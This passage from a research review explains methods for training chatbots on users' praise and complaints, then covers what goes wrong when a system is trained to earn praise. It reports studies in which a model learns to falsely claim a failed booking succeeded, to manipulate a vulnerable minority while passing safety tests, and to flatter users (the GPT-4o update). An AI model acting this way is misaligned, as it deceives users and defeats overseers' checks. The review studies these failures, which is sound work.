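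Versions that also learned to avoid criticised moves did worse than the one trained only on approved moves, and one began to produce commands that the game couldn't carry out. Chen and colleagues point out that a complaint rules out one move among a great many without identifying a good one. This is a problem for anyone training on chat logs, where most of the feedback is complaints.

### KTO

The version that produced faulty commands used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues designed it in *KTO* (2024) for data labelled only as good or bad. Many other methods need two answers to the same question and a judgement of which is better, but a user normally sees one answer and reacts to it.

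For a question *x* and an answer *y*, KTO compares the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, with a frozen copy from before training, π<sub>ref</sub>:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A positive *r* means that training has made the answer more likely. Training then tries to minimise the average of this loss:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] & \text{if the user praised the answer} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] & \text{if the user criticised it} \end{cases}$$

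Here σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, and β, often 0.1, sets how quickly it levels off. The weights λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> determine how much praise and complaints count. The reference point *z*₀ measures how far the model has drifted overall from its frozen copy. If training raises the probability of a praised answer only by changing the model's behaviour in general, *z*₀ rises with *r* and the loss hardly falls. To lower the loss, the model has to learn more precisely what was good about the answer.

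At the start, *r* and *z*₀ are both 0, so with weights of 1 every example has a loss of 0.5. If a praised answer later has *r* = 12 while *z*₀ is 2, its loss is 1 − σ(1), or about 0.27. If *r* reaches 52 and *z*₀ is still 2, the loss is below 0.01 and further increases make almost no difference. The curve is also flat at the other end, so a praised answer that has become very unlikely under the model has little effect on training. This gives some protection against mislabelled remarks, but correct labels that are hard to learn from may also have little effect.

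Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With fifteen complaints for each piece of praise, and λ<sub>U</sub> set to 1, this puts λ<sub>D</sub> between 15 and 22.5. One sarcastic "thanks" that the detector mislabels as praise would then count as much as fifteen or more complaints. In their tests, KTO matched or beat a standard method that learns from pairs, even after they discarded 90% of the good examples. But they made the labels by splitting up comparisons between answers, and such comparisons are cleaner than passing remarks in a chat.

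Don-Yehiya and colleagues balanced their data by leaving out most of the complaints. Training with KTO then raised their model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 78% to 79%.

### What the complaint was about

Liu and colleagues tested KTO on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, which could already hold a conversation. They also tried using the content of the complaints. They gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the criticised answer and the complaint, and had it write a better answer. They then trained the smaller models to give this answer to the original question. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o-mini write answers from the question alone.

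The table shows the results for Vicuna. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers on both.

| Training | MT-Bench, LMSYS data | MT-Bench, WildChat data | WildBench, LMSYS data | WildBench, WildChat data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 6.09 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.09 | 6.15 | 21.33 | 24.29 |
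| New answers to random questions | 6.37 | 6.19 | 28.90 | 28.74 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.53 | 6.38 | 28.65 | 27.97 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.68 | 6.86 | 24.47 | 23.38 |

Training on polarity alone barely changed Vicuna's score on the easier benchmark and lowered its score on the harder one. KTO with the WildChat data did raise Mistral's MT-Bench score, from 3.09 to 5.08. Mistral started much lower, so it may have been learning to converse, as it did from random answers in the earlier experiment. Training on new answers to random WildChat questions raised its score higher, to 5.96.

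Using the complaint to write answers, instead of writing them from the question alone, raised MT-Bench scores in three of four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. It lowered WildBench scores in all four. With the WildChat data, Mistral's WildBench score fell from 51.66 to 31.80.

Liu and colleagues suggest that users in WildBench already state what they want in their requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. Suppose someone asks how vaccines work and then says "shorter, please". The complaint is valid, but it reflects that user's preference rather than a fault in the answer. Training on the shortened answer teaches the model to be brief with everyone who asks about vaccines, including people who want the detail.

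One remedy is to record such preferences separately for each user. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) includes one prompt for rewriting an unsatisfactory answer in light of the follow-up, and another for listing up to five points about how a user likes the model to respond, based on that user's messages. If a preference for short answers is recorded in one user's list, there is less reason to make answers short for everyone.

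### A reward model between users and chatbot

Peng and colleagues got better results from polarity by cleaning the labels and training a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how satisfied a user would be with an answer. They then used its scores to train the chatbot. For the reward model's training data, they had a language model sort follow-ups from WildChat into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They discarded the neutral ones, which left about 186,000 examples in the other four levels.

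For each answer, the reward model estimates the probability that the user's reaction would be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Training uses only the order of the levels, so nobody has to decide how much better a "thank you" is than a follow-up question. The final score, however, treats the levels as equally spaced.

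The larger version, with eight billion parameters, chose the better of two answers 69.7% of the time on the hardest part of the RM-Bench test. The best of eight conventional reward models, some of them much larger, scored 62.8%. On another test, RewardBench, the eight-billion-parameter model scored 86.0%, while the best of the others scored 95.1%. It was built on Qwen3, which is newer than the models underlying the others, so user feedback may not fully explain its performance. For the same amount of data, reward models trained on remarks from ten times as many users did better. Using the reward model's scores to train a chatbot improved the chatbot's mathematics, instruction following and creative writing.

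Correcting a few bad labels had a large effect. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, so some good refusals were labeled as bad. The researchers corrected 572 of these labels, about 0.3% of the data. In the smaller version of the reward model, this raised accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on requests that a chatbot should refuse. It also lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0% on normal requests that a chatbot should answer, so the reward model now favored refusals too much.

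### Learning every night from polite users

A model that keeps learning from its own work can also repeatedly train on the same kind of mistake. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models shop for simulated users, with 30 new tasks a day. Each night the models trained on the attempts that a separate model judged successful. That model read the user's request and reaction but never saw the result.

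The first version of this judge mistook "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" for full praise. The second had seen more examples of polite disappointment but still made such mistakes, and three of its five runs collapsed after the shopping models trained on failed attempts on the first night. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed about as well as models trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work. Kongsilp attributes this to a shortage of training examples, since a cautious judge accepts few attempts.

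Across 97 two-week runs, models that trained on a larger share of failures ended up worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Interpreting remarks more accurately can't always keep failures out of the training data, because users may not know that the agent failed. In a second set of tasks, simulated customers saw only their conversation with the agent, not the database that showed whether it had done what they asked. The judge interpreted the customers' remarks correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

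### Comparing each word with and without the reply

Some newer methods learn from users' remarks without turning them into scores. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe that a chatbot can often fix its answer after reading a complaint. They train the model to respond from the start as it would have if it had known what the user would say next.

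In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." The program shows the same model the original question together with this objection and asks how likely each *token* (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) of the old answer would now be. The credit for token *i* is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p_i(\text{with the reply})}{p_i(\text{without the reply})}$$

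where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to token *i*, based on the conversation so far and the earlier tokens of the answer. The table uses made-up probabilities to show how this works.

| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.07 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
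| wet | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 |

The comma gets most of the blame, because that is where the model continued instead of stopping. The later words get little blame because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, and after "YES, water is" the word "wet" is likely either way. A single score of −1 would also have lowered the probability of "YES", which followed the instruction.

Training then makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely. The update has the same form as COACH's, but with a separate feedback value for each token instead of one for the whole action. No program has to find the feedback first, because unrelated messages produce almost no credit. If the user's next message asks for 27 × 4, for example, it hardly changes what the model would have written in the earlier email, so the credit is close to zero.

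Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback. The table shows two of the models before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
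| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 |

These gains are modest, but training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the data, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The useful information must therefore have come from the users' replies. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but lost 0.6 points on mathematics and coding.

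The method can also adapt a model to one person. In one test, Qwen3-4B trained with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, another model judged it better than the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, Qwen3-4B adapted to the new preference.

However, the method can't distinguish a complaint from a new request. In another example, a user asks the model to rewrite a draft email in a formal tone, and the words "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative credit. This is appropriate if the first draft was too casual for its purpose. But if the user was happy with the draft and also needed a formal version for someone else, the model learns to avoid something that was fine, much like the model that became too brief about vaccines. The method also assumes the user's facts are correct, so a confident but wrong correction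 can teach the model an error.

### Putting the praise before the question

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* trains a model to produce an answer given the question and the feedback that answer received. The feedback comes before the question, instead of after the answer as usual. In use, the system puts praise before a new question, and the model writes an answer that would deserve it.

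In theory, this reweights the original model's answers:

$$\pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, remark}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{remark} \mid \text{question, answer})$$

Suppose the original model gives a careless answer 80% of the time and a careful one 20% of the time. A user would call the careless answer "clear and correct" 10% of the time and the careful one 60% of the time. Careless answers that get this praise would then make up 8% of all answers, and careful ones 12%, so a model asked for a "clear and correct" answer should give the careful one 12/20, or 60%, of the time.

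Complaints are useful here because the model learns from them what kinds of answers people complain about. On one set of mathematics problems, the trained model got 68.5% right after a remark full of praise and 17.1% after a damning one. Mixed remarks also don't have to be reduced to a single score. A model trained on "correct but long-winded" and "short but wrong" may be able to write an answer that is both correct and short.

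The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-5-nano wrote all the remarks. The first stage of training raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 28.8%. In a second stage, the model answered questions preceded by praise, received new remarks on its answers and trained on those, which raised accuracy to 38.7%. A standard reinforcement learning method that used numerical scores from GPT-5-nano did about as well, reaching 38.4%. Training on remarks still relied on numbers to prepare the data, since the researchers used correctness to choose answers for the first stage and scores to decide which remarks counted as praise.

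In a smaller test, remarks in the style of ordinary users led to 32.8% accuracy and remarks in the style of expert reviewers to 35.3%. Even the casual remarks raised accuracy by nearly six points over the untrained model. When the second stage included praise for brevity, such as "concise", the model's answers got shorter and shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers removed that praise. All the remarks concerned single answers, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work in a real conversation.

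### Steering towards one user's taste

A system can also learn from follow-ups without retraining the model at all. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, use the *hidden states* of a language model, the lists of numbers it computes internally while it writes. For each past conversation *s* with a user, they subtract the hidden state for the first answer, *h*<sub>*s*,first</sub>, from the one for a later answer that followed the user's feedback. They then average the differences over all *S* conversations:

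$$v = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \big(h_{s,\text{later}} - h_{s,\text{first}}\big)$$

When the user asks something new, the system adds α*v* to the model's hidden states, where α sets the strength. If a user asks for a derivation in a conversation about physics and for missing steps in one about tax, averaging should largely cancel out the physics and the tax and leave something like "show more of the reasoning".

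The researchers simulated 40 users from public LinkedIn profiles, each with 60 conversations, and tested the method on ten new topics per user. A language model with access to the profile compared pairs of answers, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. The best setting raised Qwen3-8B's rating from 1364 to 1605, which corresponds to beating the original model in about 80% of comparisons.

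Much of this gain may not come from personalization. In a check with five users, answers steered by the right user's *v* rated only 32 to 72 points higher on Qwen3-8B than answers steered by someone else's. If these ratings are comparable with the main results, using the wrong user's *v* would still give most of the 241-point improvement. The simulated users may have wanted similar things, or answers that follow any feedback may be better. A single *v* also can't represent a preference that depends on the task, such as wanting short emails but long explanations.

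### Which part of the conversation gets the credit?

Most of these methods assume that a remark concerns the answer just before it, which isn't always true. Suppose a user plans a holiday with a chatbot over five messages and then writes "you've ignored my budget". The mistake may have been the choice of hotel in the first answer, but the system counts the complaint against the fifth, which was a good list of museums. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes want to revise an earlier answer, but their labels always refer to the latest one.

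Chen and colleagues' model still failed in 18% of games, while pairs of people always succeeded. The researchers suspect that poor credit assignment over long histories is the cause. But the model also had much less data from later turns, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Some systems deliberately spread credit over several answers. When a user praises an answer, Peng and colleagues also count a neutral message within two turns as positive if it is similar enough to the praising message. This added about 12,300 positive examples, and the researchers agreed with 90% of the 20 they checked. Kongsilp trains on every step of a successful shopping attempt, typically three or four steps, so a pointless search gets the same credit as the right purchase. UPSHIFT got its best results by comparing the first and last answers in each conversation, which captures everything the user asked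 for along the way.

A remark can also concern only part of an answer, or say two things at once. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled, one user called an answer good and asked the model to continue from step 17. A single label can record either the praise or the suggestion that something was missing, but not both. Comparing tokens with and without the reply avoids this choice because it can give different parts of an answer different credit.

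The same comparison might help assign credit to earlier answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply it only to the answer just before the user's message, but a program could calculate it for every answer in the conversation. Since unrelated messages produce almost no credit, "you've ignored my budget" should lower the probability of the expensive hotel and barely change that of the list of museums. Researchers could test this on conversations in which people have marked the answer that each complaint refers to.

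## What goes wrong when a system is trained to earn praise?

Even if a program finds every evaluative remark in a chatbot's logs, scores it correctly and matches it to the answer it refers to, the people who comment may not be typical users, and an answer can earn praise without being good.

### The people who comment

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 900 of them are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users praise it and 20% of the dissatisfied ones complain, it gets 18 compliments and 20 complaints. Only 47% of the comments are positive, although 90% of the users are satisfied.

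Changes in that percentage are also hard to interpret, because a chatbot that invites more thanks can look almost as improved as one that halves its failures. If satisfaction rises from 90% to 95% and users' commenting habits stay the same, 66% of comments will be positive. If satisfaction stays at 90% but satisfied users become twice as likely to say thanks, 64% will be.

The bias also affects what a model learns when users want different things. If 90% of users like plain answers and comment on 1% of the answers they get, while 10% like gushing answers and comment on 20%, the second group writes 69% of the comments. Cobot kept separate estimates for each user partly to avoid this problem, but this doesn't help with users who never comment.

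Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model satisfaction and the decision to give feedback separately. They built their method, ImplicitRM, for signals such as copying, liking or sharing an answer. These signals have no negative counterpart, because a user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it or may just not have needed a copy. For each answer,

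$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

where Y* is 1 if the user is satisfied, T is 1 if the user is ready to act, and Y is 1 if the log shows a copy. One network estimates the probability *p* that the user is satisfied, and another estimates the probability *t* that the user is ready to act. If the log shows no copy, the probability that the user was satisfied anyway is

$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{no copy}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

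If a user has a probability *p* = 0.8 of being satisfied with an answer, the effect of not copying it depends on *t*, the probability that a satisfied user would copy it. Assuming dissatisfied users never copy, a missing copy lowers the probability of satisfaction to 29% for a factual question where *t* is 0.9, but only to 79% in a casual chat where *t* is 0.05. Training uses these probabilities instead of treating every uncopied answer as bad.

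The researchers tested the method on three datasets of rated answers, simulating which satisfied users would give feedback. On a safety dataset, the resulting reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a model that counted every missing signal as a dislike. On two datasets about general quality, it explained 31% compared with 12%, and 52% compared with 15%.

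A version for remarks would need separate probabilities of commenting for satisfied and dissatisfied users, since both can comment. It also couldn't assume that every recorded signal is sincerely positive, because a user may say "great" sarcastically. A deeper problem is that the logs show only the product of *p* and *t*. A copying rate of 4% could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and 5% of those copy the answer, or that 5% are satisfied and 80% of those copy it. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the method has already estimated these probabilities correctly.

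*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows how much thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can mislead when dissatisfied users respond more often. In its simulation, about 62% of the answers were good, but dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, and the plain average of the ratings was 26%. Methods that tried to correct this without outside knowledge of response rates missed the true figure by 22 to 33 points. A method that started from rough rates, about 7% for satisfied users and two and a half times that for dissatisfied ones, estimated 55%, with a margin of error from 38% to 72%.

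A feedback channel shows how many people complained but not what share of the dissatisfied users did, so operators can't read such rates off it, as Morandi and Viswanathan think they can. In the example with 1,000 users, complaints outnumber praise by only 1.1 to 1, although dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to comment. Someone who assumed they were 2.5 times as likely would conclude that 69% of users were satisfied. When satisfied and dissatisfied simulated users were equally likely to respond, the correction was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average. An operator could get a better estimate of the ratio by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied.

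### Praise for the wrong answers

Even a perfectly representative sample of praise can reward the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues measured the toxicity of 6,000 user messages in three groups, which were requests whose answers drew praise, requests whose answers drew complaints, and random messages. In both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, the requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read them and found that users tended to praise the model for complying with improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules, and their praise encouraged it to go further.

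The difference was small, and the requests that led to praised answers in WildChat also had the highest average quality, so much of that praise may have been deserved. But better sentiment scoring wouldn't remove the undeserved praise, because a user who has just obtained something harmful may be sincerely pleased.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

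In another setting, users sought support for harmful wishes such as taking drugs, and only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise that 2% from hints in the conversation and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely changed, because the tests didn't contain those hints.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a training method can find and exploit even a rare weakness in the feedback. It can't show how often real people reward bad behaviour, because the researchers wrote the simulated users to reward it.

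### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The update had made the model more prone to *sycophancy*, meaning flattery or agreement that the facts don't justify. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

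The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

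Before its release, the update generally did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users. OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as one measure in such user trials, so the trial probably judged the update partly by the same signal that had helped train it.

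The feedback in this episode came from buttons, not from sentences converted into reward, so it doesn't show that training on written praise causes flattery. It doesn't isolate the effect of the buttons either, because several things changed at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. But a remark reduced to +1 has the same weakness as a thumbs-up, since someone who enjoys being agreed with can reward the model either way. Keeping the full sentence may offer some protection, because the wording can help separate evidence that the answer was good ("Thanks, that fixed the bug") from pleasure at being agreed with ("Thanks, I knew I was right"), which is a reason to check the answer.

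### Hearts, goodbyes and regret

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a single approval signal in Meta's chatbot. Users could attach a heart to a message, and did so for about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). They then tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

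| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts in 100,000 messages. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also sometimes said goodbye to people who had just greeted it. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The word got credit just for being present, like the blue circle collected along with the pink squares.

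Users can also rate an answer before they see its consequences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming that others were persecuting the user. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

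Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. But ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users hadn't noticed. The ratings applied to whole conversations, so they can't show whether the same people would have disliked a more careful answer. In a separate sample of unrated conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.

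### How a slight preference for agreement can grow

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much people prefer answers that agree with the user, using three public datasets of people's choices between answers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

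| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing users | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The preference is weak overall, and some of it is appropriate because the user was right. But the 23.4% figure for invalid moral claims is worrying. It comes from Chatbot Arena, whose voters are the closest of the three groups to ordinary chatbot users.

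A slight preference can have a large effect if training pushes hard enough. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the number β stands for this pressure. In the standard theory, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward *r*:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its answers, and people choose a flattering answer over a plain one 55% of the time. Fitting a reward to these choices in the usual way gives flattery an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The share of flattering answers then rises to 23% with β at 1, 65% with β at 10, and 93% with β at 20.

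Real training doesn't always have this effect. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best of up to 32 answers, the share of answers that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions barely changed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks at each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

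These models learned from prepared pairs of answers, not from live reactions, so the results don't rule out a role for thumbs ratings in OpenAI's update. But they suggest that a model would still be sycophantic if its developer stopped using feedback from users.

### Testing the remedies

One response to dubious praise is to learn only from criticism, as Liu and colleagues did with mixed results. Complaints are good at locating failures. In the example with 1,000 users, 20 of the 100 dissatisfied users complain, while 18 of the 900 satisfied users give praise. But a model trained to avoid complaints still has an incentive to please. In the booking experiment, hiding the error avoided bad ratings as effectively as it earned good ones. Using complaints to choose which answers to investigate is safer than using them as penalties.

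Another option is to treat praise as evidence about what users want rather than as the goal. The invented figures below show how this could remove the incentive to flatter.

| Answer | Chance of praise if correct | Chance of praise if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 6% | 6% |
| Plain | 4% | 1% |

A model trained to earn praise will always flatter, because flattering answers earn praise 6% of the time and plain ones 4%. If a learner instead treats praise as evidence, praise for a plain answer multiplies the odds that it was correct by four, while praise for a flattering answer leaves the odds unchanged. However, someone has to check a sample of answers to estimate these rates of praise.

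Kleine Buening and colleagues' method needs no such estimates, because it compares each word's probability with and without the user's reply. But it probably wouldn't prevent flattery. If a user replies "Thanks, I knew I was right", the words that agreed with the user look more likely in hindsight, so training reinforces them. The dog-training experiments support treating praise as evidence, but the teachers in them could see everything the dog did. No published study seems to have tested whether treating praise as evidence reduces flattery with real users.

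Correcting for who comments addresses only the first fault. If most users enjoy flattery, even a perfectly weighted sample will reward it. The correction also doesn't protect a vulnerable minority, since a model that can recognise 2% of its users can still earn more reward by treating them differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and giving less weight to parts of a dataset where people reward agreement with invalid claims. The low figures for Community Alignment are encouraging, although its conversations also differ from those in the other two datasets.

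Combining praise with other measures of quality is the most directly tested approach, and the results depend on how the measures are combined. In Meta's chatbot, the reward model for hearts penalised some valid refusals, and Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the chatbot kept most of its helpfulness, and the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes.

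When a reward is a weighted sum of helpfulness and predicted hearts, a high enough hearts score can make up for a poor answer. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for predicted hearts, while another scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the totals are 0.66 and 0.69, so the less helpful answer wins. Han and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, counting hearts only among answers that already score high enough for helpfulness.

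Williams and colleagues also tried mixing safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could make a harmful model look safe. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which the second model was less likely to detect.

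A judge meant to prevent sycophancy can also introduce it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, which they chose because these values seemed likely to favour sycophancy. A small model trained on these criteria agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played down the same values.

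After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, allow poor behaviour to block a release even when users' ratings were good, and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The measure of long-term satisfaction needs to be chosen carefully. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active a week later, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

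The most useful additional measure checks what the user can't see. In the booking task, the booking system's records would have shown that no ticket existed, so neither the lie nor the attempt to talk the user out of the trip would have counted as success. Relationship advice leaves no such record. A rating collected weeks later could catch some of the regret that Sharma and colleagues observed, but not the harm to people who still believe what the chatbot told them.
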